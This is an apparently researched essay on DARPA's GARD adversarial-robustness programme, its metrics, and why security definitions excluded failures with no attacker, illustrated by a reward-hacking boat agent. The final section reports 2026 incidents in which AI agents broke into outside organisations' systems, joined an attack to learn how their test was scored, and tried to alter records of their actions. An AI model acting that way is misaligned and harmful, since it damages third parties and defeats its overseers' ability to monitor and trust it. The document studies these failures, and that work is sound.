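Armory, built by Two Six Technologies, tests a defence against a chosen set of attacks and scenarios in a way that others can repeat. It takes most of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that Microsoft's Counterfit also used. IBM started ART before GARD began, and the programme paid to extend it.

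MITRE supplied APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in real places. *APRICOT* (2019) says each patch is meant to make a detector report one of ten kinds of object that isn't there. Because the patches are already printed and photographed, a tester can't redesign them to get around a new defence. Armory later added a version with green screens in the scenes, where software can insert a new patch and match the lighting. In that version, one attack succeeded 99% of the time with or without compression as a defence.

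Google contributed a set of deliberately broken defences, which DARPA calls "test dummies". Each represents a common idea that doesn't work, so researchers can practise finding out why. Many researchers needed this practice. For example, *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes a defence that a leading security conference had accepted, although its evaluation departed from a published checklist in ways that made the defence's weakness obvious. A proper attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

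Draper wanted the tools in use before large-scale attacks began. In the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast *How to secure AI systems*, he said that malware makers had already used such an attack in 2017 to fool a detector sold by "Syvance" (the transcript's spelling, presumably of Cylance). MITRE's collection of cases attributes the attack on Cylance to researchers, so it is weaker evidence of a criminal threat than he suggested.

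### What the research teams achieved

GARD had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the defences, while companies and MITRE did most of the testing work.

Intel led one team, which included Georgia Tech. According to Intel, the team tried to defend object detectors by checking whether a model's detections were coherent in space, time and meaning. For example, a pedestrian who disappears for a single frame of video is probably still there. Intel Labs has published the team's code and trained models.

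Intel's researchers also built a tool that makes test pictures in a driving simulator. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022) explain in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* that researchers mostly paste changes onto existing photographs, which an attacker in the street can't do. In the simulator, a patch goes through the same light and camera effects as everything around it.

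Armory tested object detectors on simulated street scenes. In one test of 20 pictures, reported in Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, a patch raised the number of objects a detector reported that weren't there from about 4 per picture to 43. Another detector, which also used depth readings, was more accurate without an attack, but its accuracy score fell from 0.90 to 0.50 under attack. Compression raised the score to only 0.57, a DFOM of less than 0.2. These results cover undefended models and a simple baseline defence, and Armory's tables don't include the new defences that the teams submitted.

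The most complete public results for a GARD defence are in "Segment and Complete", by researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Maryland. Their defence finds a patch, blacks it out and gives the rest of the picture to an ordinary detector. One network marks the pixels it classifies as part of a patch. A second step assumes the patch is square and covers every square that fits the marked pixels closely enough. If the network is wrong about only a limited share of the pixels, the second step is guaranteed to cover the whole patch.

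The first network alone helped little when attackers also targeted it, raising the detector's score against the 100-pixel patches from 14.4 to 18.7. Training the network on patches designed to fool it raised the score to 40.5, and adding the square-covering step raised it to 44.0.

Liu and colleagues didn't report DARPA's measures, but their table has the four numbers needed to calculate them. The baseline is adversarial training, and all the attacks are adaptive.

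| Pictures | Patch width in pixels | $N$ | $P$ | $B$ | $M$ | DFOM | DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 75 | 49.0 | 19.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 0.82 | 6.4 |
| Everyday scenes | 100 | 49.0 | 14.4 | 18.6 | 44.0 | 0.86 | 7.0 |
| Everyday scenes | 125 | 49.0 | 9.9 | 13.9 | 39.2 | 0.75 | 7.3 |
| Overhead views | 50 | 27.2 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 24.4 | 0.85 | 4.3 |
| Overhead views | 75 | 27.2 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 23.0 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
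| Overhead views | 100 | 27.2 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 22.1 | 0.77 | 8.8 |

Every row beats both Phase 2 goals for images. The DIBD figures beat the final goal as well, but no DFOM reaches 0.95. This is a good result, but the team ran its own tests and reported averages, and it is easier to get an average above a threshold than to get nine samples out of ten above it.

The DIBD figures are high largely because the baseline defence, adversarial training, was weak. It recovered only 4.2 of the 34.6 points lost to the 100-pixel patch, and it lowered the score on ordinary pictures by 8.8 points, from 49.0 to 40.2. It therefore raises the average score only if at least about two thirds of the pictures contain a patch. Neither of DARPA's measures reflects this loss, because neither includes the defended model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. "Segment and Complete" kept the score on ordinary pictures at 49.0.

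The defence also helped against printed patches. On 138 photographs from APRICOT, it cut the number of successful attacks from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). The patches were designed for other detectors, which explains why so few worked even without the defence.

Results for audio were further from the programme's goals. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) tested a defence that resynthesises a recording before the software transcribes it. The defence stopped attackers from making the software produce the words they chose, but the two speech recognition systems tested still got 37% and 48% of the spoken words wrong. GARD's final phase required a defence to recover at least 95% of the lost accuracy.

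No public table seems to compare the teams' results with the programme's goals. DARPA's summary page, *GARD*, lists the tools and their makers but gives no scores. Outsiders can check a defence whose authors published enough numbers, but they can't tell how many teams passed a phase or whether any met the final goals.

Draper said in 2023 that practice was ahead of theory. Engineers who choose an encryption key know roughly how much security each extra bit adds, but he said nobody could make a similar estimate for a defended model. He didn't expect anyone to find a permanent defence, and hoped instead that developers would build on a shared toolbox, so that a new defence could reach all of them quickly. This goal was much less ambitious than Siegelmann's aim of machine learning that can't be deceived, but probably more realistic.

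### The Pentagon's AI office and SABER

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the agency had given some of its tools and capabilities to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon had created in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

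The transfer of the testing software had begun earlier. The AI office's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme provides software for testing the military's models. Two Six Technologies' *Armory open-source strategy* explains that the company started a JATIC version of Armory in 2023 as a copy of the GARD version, then changed it radically. The JATIC version replaced the original, which the company planned to archive in 2024, according to its *Armory-library*. IBM also made a version of ART for JATIC, called HEART. IBM Research's *DoD Tutorial* introduces HEART through a story about a researcher looking for a way to test a model.

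Turek also spoke of "state-of-the-art defenses", but the parts of the transfer that outsiders can trace are mostly testing tools. These help a buyer find out how easily a model fails, but don't by themselves make it harder to fool.

Draper had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a related programme would deal more specifically with the military (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). In March 2025 DARPA announced one that fits the description, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the 24-month programme will build a model AI red team. In realistic exercises, the team will attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years.

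With SABER, DARPA asks for new ways to attack such systems, whereas with GARD it asked for defences and limited its teams to published attacks. The aim changed because researchers had tested nearly all their attacks in simulations or controlled laboratories, so little was known about real conditions. Six years after the GARD call, DARPA still couldn't say how well an adversarial patch works on a moving vehicle in dust and poor light, and *SABER* states that the risks to AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

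### Defences against evasion in 2025 and 2026

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) independently tested "Segment and Complete" in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They compared it with eight other methods on 11 detectors, using patches from 13 kinds of attack. The detectors' average score for finding people was 30.7 without a defence and 60.9 with "Segment and Complete". The GARD defence was the fastest of the nine but the sixth most effective. The most effective, NutNet, averaged 76.5.

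One of the methods that beat it, with an average of 71.6, was an older defence that smooths out areas of sharp contrast. In the 2021 tests, that defence had barely helped against adaptive attacks, scoring 15.9 compared with 14.4 for the undefended detector. Zheng and colleagues' main comparison used patches designed to fool the detectors but not the defences. In separate tests, they found that adaptive attacks could largely get past existing defences. The two studies used different detectors and pictures, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the ranking of defences clearly depends on how much the attacker knows about them.

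Patches are hard to stop because the attacker can change the covered area as much as they like. Even the older problem of slight changes to the whole picture is unsolved. Researchers track it on a public leaderboard called RobustBench, which tests each model with the same combination of four attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for a group of RobustBench models on 1,000 photographs, when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Eleven of the models were 70% to 79% accurate on the original photographs and 39% to 54% accurate on the attacked ones. Six others resisted a similar attack better.

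Under attack, those eleven models kept between 52% and 71% of their ordinary accuracy. DARPA's final goal was to recover 95% of the accuracy lost, measured against an undefended model, which would usually have started out more accurate. The attack was also the kind that researchers have studied longest.

Work on the problem may be slowing. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, used 98 RobustBench models for small colour images, all dating from 2018 to 2024. Testing is also still unreliable. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, complains that evaluators fail to notice gradient masking, in which a defence merely hides the gradient that the attack follows. JPEG compression gave a false impression of safety for much the same reason.

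Researchers still use GARD's tools to design attacks. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) used ART to make T-shirt patches meant to cause a simulated self-driving car to mistake pedestrians for stop signs. The researchers developed the patches on a substitute model, without access to the car's own model. Draper had worried most about self-driving cars, because their failures can kill people.

Many researchers have moved on to language models, where the prospects look worse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that ten years of work left even the problem of small changes to images "largely unsolved", and that chatbots are harder to defend in nearly every respect. An attacker can type anything, so there is no equivalent of the limit on how much each pixel can change. Text also changes in whole words, which makes it difficult to search for the worst input by following a gradient.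 People still find better attacks than programs do. In October 2025, researchers using adaptive attacks got past all twelve published language-model defences they tried.

DARPA's measures would be difficult to apply to these systems. $N$, $P$, $B$ and $M$ all depend on a task with right answers that a program can count, and a chatbot's free-text replies can't be scored that way. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers often use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and that an attacker may be able to fool that model as well. A defence can score perfectly by refusing every request, so testers also need to measure how useful the chatbot still is.

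## How security definitions left out a system's own objectives

DARPA's two measures compare a model's performance with and without an attack, so a failure that happens without an attacker affects neither score. Most other projects of the period also left out such failures, and the people who ran them usually admitted it.

### The scope statements side by side

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out | Reason given |
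|---|---|---|---|
| GARD call, February 2019 | Attacks that manipulate a model's inputs | Agent models and AI strategy | They are broad problems that suit other programmes |
| NIST's draft, October 2019 | Attacks by people with malevolent intentions | Design flaws, data biases | The research literature on attacks doesn't cover them |
| Microsoft's bug bar, November 2019 | Intentional failures | Accidental failures | None |
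| Interviews with 28 organisations, 2020 | Failures caused by a malicious attacker | Reward hacking, distributional shift, common corruptions, natural adversarial examples | None |
| Threat Matrix, October 2020 | Techniques of malicious adversaries | Nothing by name | None |

Tabassi and colleagues were summarising other people's research for NIST, and they left out design flaws because that research did. They didn't claim that such flaws were less serious. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, defined the field's limits more bluntly on its project page, writing that adversarial machine learning "is conducted by malicious actors".

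Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues listed the exclusion of four failures among the limitations of the interviews, along with the lack of start-ups. All four appear in the second table of Microsoft's catalogue, which lists six.

The Threat Matrix did not need to exclude accidents explicitly, because its purpose already ruled them out. In the September 2020 draft, MITRE informally defined the subject as "subverting machine learning systems for fun and profit". In the interview MITRE published about the matrix, Charles Clancy said AI had to be "as safe as possible from attackers", a much narrower aim than making it safe in general.

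DARPA excluded certain problems from GARD but was less restrictive about which kinds of system teams could study. Teams could work on defending systems with "substantial levels of autonomy" and systems that use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. NIST's draft also lists reinforcement learning among the things an attacker might target. Both GARD and the NIST draft therefore covered failures of a game-playing agent, but only if an attacker caused them.

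### The boat that didn't finish the race

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed a high score would mean a well-run race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

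The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It circled there, timing its movement to knock them over just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

This case has no attacker and no manipulated input. The targets were a normal part of the game, the agent saw them correctly, and the mistake was OpenAI's choice of score. The agent itself doesn't fit the definition of an adversary that SEI recommended to NIST, because it was free to steer anywhere in the game and got around no protection. Clark and Amodei did write that a badly chosen reward can lead an agent to "subvert its environment", and MITRE used the same verb for human attackers.

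If the targets had originally been laid out so that only finishing the race earned a high score, and a saboteur had moved three of them into the lagoon before training, the trained agent would have circled in exactly the same way. But nearly every institution would have treated it differently.

| Institution | The boat as it happened | The boat after sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's catalogue | Reward hacking | Poisoning |
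| Microsoft's threat guide and bug bar | No entry and no rating | Poisoning, rated Critical or Important |
| NIST's 2019 draft | Out of scope, as a design flaw | Poisoning that violates integrity |
| GARD | No attack to defend against | Open to a team working on poisoning and reinforcement learning |
| Threat Matrix | No entry | A poisoning case, like Tay |
| Early AI red teams | No outsider to imitate | A normal subject for an exercise |

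These answers are inferences from the institutions' definitions and practice, because none of them seems to have assessed the boat.

Only Microsoft's catalogue, by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, has an entry for reward hacking, and it gives no example of its own, only a link to a public list of cases. The entry for poisoning, by contrast, describes an experiment on medical data in which adding 8% malicious samples changed the recommended dose of a blood thinner by about 75% for half the patients.

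### Severity scores for the boat

The severity of the boat's behaviour is hard to rate on existing scales. CVSS defines the impact of a flaw as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality and availability were intact, since nobody read any secret data and the game kept running. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues define integrity as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system, and nobody had modified it without permission. When none of the three is lost, CVSS gives a score of 0, regardless of its other metrics.

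Microsoft's current severity scale for AI also depends on what an attacker gains. It rates a prompt injection that lets someone steal another user's data as Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the victim has to click on something. Nobody gained anything from the boat's behaviour, so the scale can't rate it.

DARPA's Defense Figure of Merit has a worse problem, because it could count the circling as a success. Suppose testers used the game score instead of accuracy, and that human players average 100 points. The agent averages 120. With no attack, $N$ and $P$ are both 120, so the formula divides by zero:

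$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} = \frac{M-120}{120-120}$$

If an attacker alters the picture that the agent sees, its score might fall from 120 to 60. A defence that restores the score to 120 has a DFOM of (120 − 60)/(120 − 60) = 1, a perfect result, even though the boat is back in the lagoon. The measure uses the undisturbed system as the standard of good behaviour. This makes sense for a classifier that reads road signs correctly, but not for a system whose undisturbed behaviour is the problem.

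### Who would have dealt with it

In its 2020 announcement of the Threat Matrix, Microsoft named the teams that protected its models against "active attacks", including the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team. These teams had no obvious reason to work on a failure like the boat's, which involved no attacker.

The Microsoft group best placed to address reward hacking was probably Aether, a company committee that advised engineers on making machine learning "safe, secure, and reliable". That description is broad enough to include reward hacking. But an Aether working group also produced the bug bar, a severity guide that Marshall and colleagues limited to malicious behaviour.

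The OpenAI researchers who had trained the agent dealt with the problem themselves. They suggested letting an agent imitate human players, asking people to judge some of its runs, or training it on many games so that it would learn that the goal of a race is usually to finish. These methods all change how the agent learns its goal. A security team could do little with them, since there was no account to block or intruder to remove.

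Other researchers also studied the boat as a fault in the reward. DeepMind (2020) used it to explain reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to its real goal. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most, unless the extra rewards are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives every position $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards each move from $s$ to $s'$ by the change in that value:

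$$F(s,s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the boat goes from position 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, its rewards are $\Phi(2)-\Phi(1)$, $\Phi(3)-\Phi(2)$ and $\Phi(1)-\Phi(3)$, which add up to zero. The agent gains nothing by circling, so it has to get points some other way. This precisely fixes one kind of bad reward, but it doesn't help a designer who can't say which positions are valuable.

The case is also in the public AI Incident Database as *Incident 65*, which lists OpenAI as both the developer of the system and the party it harmed. The database classes the problem as "Specification", meaning that the system's behaviour didn't match its designer's true intentions. The alternatives are "Robustness", for failures due to the surroundings or inputs, and "Assurance", for systems that people can't adequately monitor or control. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues had cited a classification with the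 same three headings, so Microsoft's security staff knew of this way of sorting failures. An automatic classifier labelled the incident "Unintentional" and wrongly placed it after deployment. Unlike a CVE identifier, the record doesn't start a process that requires someone to produce a fix.

### From a definition to a division of labour

People used the scope statements to decide which failures to record, and others then used those records to decide what to measure and fund. Documents show some of these steps, but others are guesses.

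The first step is well documented. Microsoft's bug bar included only the intentional failures from the company's catalogue, so it had no entry matching the boat.

The omission also carried over from records to measurements. When Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues asked organisations what would hurt them most, the only options were the catalogue's eleven attacks, so nobody could choose reward hacking. Organisations might not have chosen it anyway, since a bank or a publisher in 2020 probably wasn't training many agents by reinforcement learning.

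Microsoft then argued for action by citing the interviews in its announcement of the Threat Matrix, which reported that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools. Nobody had produced a similar figure for reward hacking, so people who wanted more work on it may have had less evidence to offer a manager. However, no document shows that Microsoft's figure changed a budget.

The evidence about money and staff is weaker still. The same announcement mentions a $300,000 call for university research on AI security and a contest in evading machine-learning models. In the interviews, only six organisations were ready to assign staff to adversarial machine learning. These facts show where some resources went, or might have gone, but not that any would otherwise have gone to reward hacking. Without a definition centred on attackers, Microsoft might have spent the $300,000 on conventional security.

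Microsoft's and NIST's definitions also cannot have shaped every other organization's budget, because DARPA issued the GARD call in February 2019, months before the NIST draft and Microsoft's catalogue came out. GARD is still the clearest example of the steps from definition to funding, because all of them are in one document. DARPA defined the problem as attacks that manipulate inputs, chose measures that require an attack, and asked for proposals that fitted both, so a group studying why the boat circled would have needed other funding.

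### A definition that doesn't need an attacker

CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability could have covered some of these failures. It depends on whether the vulnerability allows someone or something to violate a security policy, and SEI's winter hat example applies the same test to a person who means no harm. SEI did recommend that NIST define an attack as an intentional act, but a violation can happen without an attack, so a vulnerability does not require intent.

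The CVE rules of 2020 were also flexible. Spring and colleagues explain that the program had no strict definition of a vulnerability. If a product's owner considered an issue a vulnerability, everyone else had to accept that. If an issue broke the product's security policy, the organisation assigning identifiers was supposed to count it as a vulnerability. If an issue merely had a negative impact, the organisation could decide whether to count it.

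Under the first rule, OpenAI could in principle have declared the circling a vulnerability. But a product had to be licensable or publicly available to get an identifier, and the agent was a research experiment. The harder problem is whether "finish the race" is a security policy at all. Spring and colleagues suggested that an acceptable error rate might serve as one for a classifier, and by analogy a developer could require a racing agent to finish 95% of its races. But one definition of a security policy that SEI offered NIST was a statement of the protection that "information objects" require, and a race result hardly needs protection in that sense.

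Suppose an agent like the one in OpenAI's boat game steers a real patrol boat and earns a point for each buoy it inspects. The harbour's security policy closes one basin to all traffic. If the agent learns to maximize its score by circling three buoys in the closed basin, it violates the policy, although nobody has attacked it. Circling in an open basin would waste fuel but not violate the policy. The policy test would therefore catch reward hacking only when it breaks a protective rule. It would miss OpenAI's boat unless the owner had written a rule about finishing the race.

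When Spring and colleagues set fairness aside, they also set aside a system's "fidelity to a particular substantive policy choice". They had in mind biased systems that help governments and other organisations carry out policies. The exclusion also fits a system that faithfully pursues the wrong goal, though they didn't take the idea that far. The definition was wide enough to cover some failures without an attacker, but the people using it still kept to the customary boundary of security.

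### Failures on both sides of the line

Some failures are hard to sort by intent. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) studied what happens when several systems each try to raise a score that only roughly represents their goal. He defined failures so that they could occur with or without malice.

In the simplest of his models, a higher score is good up to a threshold and harmful beyond it. Suppose the threshold is 10 and three systems each raise the score by 4. Any one or two of them are safe, but all three together raise it to 12 and cause harm that none of their owners intended.

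In some of Manheim's other cases, someone exploits a system's predictable behaviour. Some electricity markets use a known formula to set prices and decide which plants should run. An owner of several plants can schedule maintenance so that the formula produces a price that suits them. According to Manheim, Enron did this legally. Enron was working against the system, but it didn't break in or supply false data. A definition based on malice would separate this case from the accidental one, even though both depend on a score that stops matching the goal when someone optimises for it hard enough.

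Clark and Amodei noticed a closer connection between reward hacking and evasion. Suppose OpenAI fixed the boat by training a second neural network to judge how well the agent was racing. That network could have adversarial examples of its own, meaning behaviour that it scored highly for no sensible reason. The agent's training would then search for that behaviour, much as an attacker searches for an input that fools a spam filter. If $\hat{R}(b)$ is the score that the judging network gives to behaviour $b$, the two searches are

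$$\max_{|d_i| \le e} L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{b}\, \hat{R}(b)$$

An attacker who tampers with inputs changes each one by at most $e$, while an agent judged by a network can choose any behaviour the game allows, so a defence that works only against small changes may not help against the agent. A GARD team could have worked on defending the judging network from an outsider who tampered with its inputs, but the programme's scope didn't clearly extend to defending it from the agent it was judging.

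### The case for a narrow scope

There were good reasons to concentrate on attackers. When DARPA excluded general resistance to noise, it explained that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. Suppose a linear filter has 100 equally weighted inputs, each of which can move by a small fixed amount in either direction. If the directions are random, the chance that all 100 push the score the way an attacker wants is 1 in $2^{100}$, or about 1 in $10^{30}$. Even half the maximum shift requires at least 75 of the 100 to go the right way, which happens about once in 3.5 million tries. An attacker who knows the weights can choose every direction correctly and get the full shift each time.

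This argument justifies treating attackers separately from noise, which is what DARPA used it for. But training is also a search, so the argument doesn't justify leaving out reward hacking. An agent steering at random would hardly ever time its circles around three targets to when they reappeared, but OpenAI's agent learned to do it reliably.

DARPA excluded agent models and AI strategy on the grounds that they are "broad problems in themselves". This is a better defence, since a bounded problem is much easier to test. Someone testing a road-sign classifier knows the right answer for every picture and can count the mistakes. OpenAI's only ready-made test for its boat-racing agent was the game score, and the agent scored higher than people did. Counting finished races would have exposed the fault, but someone had to think of adding that check. Clark and Amodei warned that for more complicated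 tasks it is "often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what we want". DARPA could hardly have set a target such as 0.95 for a quantity that nobody could define.

Staffing was another practical limit. Most of the organisations interviewed in 2020 had no one who could handle attacks on their models. Asking the same few people to take on reward hacking as well might have left both jobs undone, particularly as fixing the boat's behaviour required researchers who could redesign its training. NIST also had a reason of its own, since its glossary covered one research field and could reasonably leave out problems that fell outside it.

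Leaving a problem out of scope does the least harm when someone else has taken responsibility for it. Microsoft's threat guide didn't rate membership inference, but a privacy group was responsible for it. The guide didn't name a group for accidental failures. DARPA wrote that agent models and AI strategy were "more appropriate to other programs" but didn't identify any.

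## Whether the choice of institutions caused the separation

Microsoft's bug bar, NIST's draft, GARD and the Threat Matrix all left out failures like the boat's. One possible reason is that the people who created them came from security, where the job is to stop attackers. But they may have copied a division that researchers had already made. Attacks and failures like the boat's may also differ so much that any institution would have separated them.

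| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Security institutions created the division | Researchers treated attacks and wrong objectives together before about 2018, and bodies outside security went on doing so |
| The institutions inherited the division | Researchers who studied wrong objectives were already setting attackers aside before 2018 |
| The problems differ too much to go together | Attempts to combine them break down, and safety bodies leave out attackers just as security bodies leave out accidents |

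More than one explanation can be partly right. An institution can inherit a division and then make it more rigid, for instance.

### The division before 2018

Amodei and colleagues set security aside in 2016 to write about accidents, three years before the GARD call, the NIST draft and Microsoft's catalogue. They sorted accidents by what had gone wrong in the design and included no category for attacks. A designer might choose the wrong objective, choose the right one but find it impractical to check often, or choose the right one but train the system on poor data.

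They also found that some kinds of accident had received far more study than others. There was a sizeable literature on systems that meet unfamiliar conditions but less on side effects and reward hacking, so they called their own treatment of those "more exploratory". They suspected that people had neglected these problems because a system has to be fairly sophisticated before it can game its reward in a dangerous way. This may help to explain NIST's draft, which summarised existing surveys, since there was a large literature on attacks but not on reward hacking.

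Other industries had separated accidents from attacks long before. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, give the example of aviation, where safety rules cover the condition of aircraft and security rules cover passenger screening and cockpit doors. Nuclear negotiators also dealt with the two separately, partly because the United States could share its methods of preventing accidents with other countries fairly easily, but sharing its security methods might have exposed weaknesses in its own systems. The separation isn't universal, since Chinese and Russian each have a single word that covers both safety and security.

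Two of that paper's authors had worked on the Threat Matrix or its case studies. Pin-Yu Chen contributed to the matrix on IBM's behalf, and Dawn Song helped attack the translation services in one of the case studies. They and their co-authors write that AI safety and AI security "have historically evolved separately". The organisers of a 2021 workshop on security and safety in machine learning likewise described two communities with different perspectives, and asked them to collaborate.

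These statements are good evidence that people in the field saw a division, but they don't show what caused it. Only Amodei and colleagues were writing before the security projects began. The case for an earlier division therefore depends largely on one paper and on practices in other industries.

### Documents that covered both

The division was never complete. Microsoft's catalogue put attacks and reward hacking in one document, and a national security body soon did the same.

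The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised Congress and the executive branch. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) sets out the practices the Commission recommended to government agencies. The Commission published a first version in July 2020 and included an updated one in its final report of March 2021, which all 15 commissioners approved.

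Horvitz and colleagues told agencies to address both intentional and unintentional failures for the sake of "security and robustness". They cited NIST's draft for attacks, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for accidents and Microsoft's catalogue for both. Their unintentional failures included reward hacking and side effects. They added objectives that leave out something people value, which they compared to the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. They also added unexpected behaviour when AI systems that different teams developed and tested separately start to interact.

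The practical advice treated attacks and objectives less evenly. Horvitz and colleagues recommended threat models that record the characteristics of attacks, but they put their main advice on objectives in a different part of the document, about American values and the rule of law. There they asked agencies to document how a system weighs its goals, such as a self-driving vehicle's speed against its safety, and to set limits that rule out unacceptable outcomes. An agency that did this might well catch a bad reward, but it could easily give the work to lawyers and ethics advisers while its security staff kept dealing only with attacks.

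The Commission's document isn't fully independent of Microsoft's, because Eric Horvitz, who chaired the Commission's work on ethics, was Microsoft's chief scientific officer. He had also co-written a 2015 article that raised the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, so he didn't need a security catalogue to learn of it. Still, the document shows that a work on national security could also cover reward hacking.

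Safety researchers also brought the subjects together. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", written in 2021 by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, grouped research problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Carlini was known for breaking defences against adversarial examples, and Schulman and Steinhardt had helped to write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. The new paper put resistance to attacks under robustness, the detection of hidden backdoors under monitoring, and wrong objectives under alignment. Qi and colleagues note that this makes many security problems part of AI safety, whereas the 2016 paper had treated security as a neighbouring field.

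A document can cover two problems more easily than a procedure can. Microsoft's catalogue covered reward hacking, but the bug bar published the same month did not. Here the choice of institution did have an effect, because Microsoft was fitting the new failures into a process it had built for attacks.

### How different the problems are

Qi and colleagues argue that safety and security call for different mathematics. To prevent accidents, a developer usually tries to reduce the average loss over the situations that the system is likely to meet:

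$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right]$$

Adversarial training instead reduces the worst loss an attacker can cause. A developer might reasonably put off fixing a fault that one user in a million sets off by accident, but an attacker who knows the trigger can set it off every time. The two groups also judge results differently. A filter that halves the number of accidents is useful, but security researchers lose most of their interest in a defence once an attack gets past it.

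The same difference affects arguments about jailbreaks. Critics point out that a jailbroken chatbot's bomb-making instructions are often too naive to be much use, so the practical danger is small. Qi and colleagues reply that, from a security point of view, the safeguard has failed whether or not anyone can use the answer. They want researchers to learn how to protect such safeguards before models become more dangerous.

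Reward hacking fits the average-case formula badly, although Qi and colleagues list it among the safety problems. Suppose an agent that acts at random would find a loophole in its reward once in a million runs, and that training consists of ten million runs. If the runs were independent, the chance of never finding the loophole would be

$$\left(1-10^{-6}\right)^{10^{7}} \approx e^{-10} \approx 0.00005$$

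or about 1 in 22,000. Once a run has found the loophole, training also makes the behaviour more likely, so the rate doesn't stay at one in a million. A designer who wants to prevent this has to think about the worst case, as a security engineer does, although the remedies differ.

Organizations concerned with safety have also left out attackers. The US Food and Drug Administration already had rules on managing the risks of medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity. In 2023 the National Science Foundation offered grants for safe learning systems but excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", almost the reverse of GARD's scope. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's report on its language model Llama 2 and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI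 security.

These cases are evidence against the idea that security institutions created the division, since other institutions made similar divisions without them. The Food and Drug Administration did so before companies had AI red teams. The Llama 2 report and the grant programme are weaker evidence, because by 2023 both could reflect a division that security institutions had helped to establish.

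The security institutions probably inherited the division and reinforced it by building it into ratings, tests and calls for proposals. The differences between the problems are a good reason to employ different specialists, but they don't explain why Microsoft's bug bar and DARPA's call named nobody to deal with wrong objectives. It is impossible to say how much work on reward hacking other institutions would have produced, partly because so few researchers were studying it.

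### Agents that entered outside systems

If the separation had followed from the nature of the problems, it should have lasted. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar's 2020 interviews left out reward hacking. He now leads a Microsoft red team with a much wider remit, and describes security and safety as facets of one thing. The team could evidently change its scope and remain a security team. But its scope has expanded more for harmful content than for wrong objectives, since Microsoft's severity scale still has no entry for reward hacking.

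In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into the systems of outside organisations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how a program would score their test. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

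In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic judged the models misaligned because they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and took harmful actions while narrowly pursuing a task.

For the affected organisations, these were ordinary break-ins, but OpenAI and Anthropic also had to explain their own systems' behaviour. In OpenAI's case, the cause looks much like reward hacking. The agents were trying to get a passing score by any available means, just as the boat had circled to collect points, and one of those means was breaking into another company's computers.

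OpenAI's agents looked for ways to alter the records of their actions because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. A security analyst would call this log tampering, while an alignment researcher would call the same act hiding a reward hack.

Anthropic changed its classification within two months. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet and the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". In its September assessment, the company conceded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

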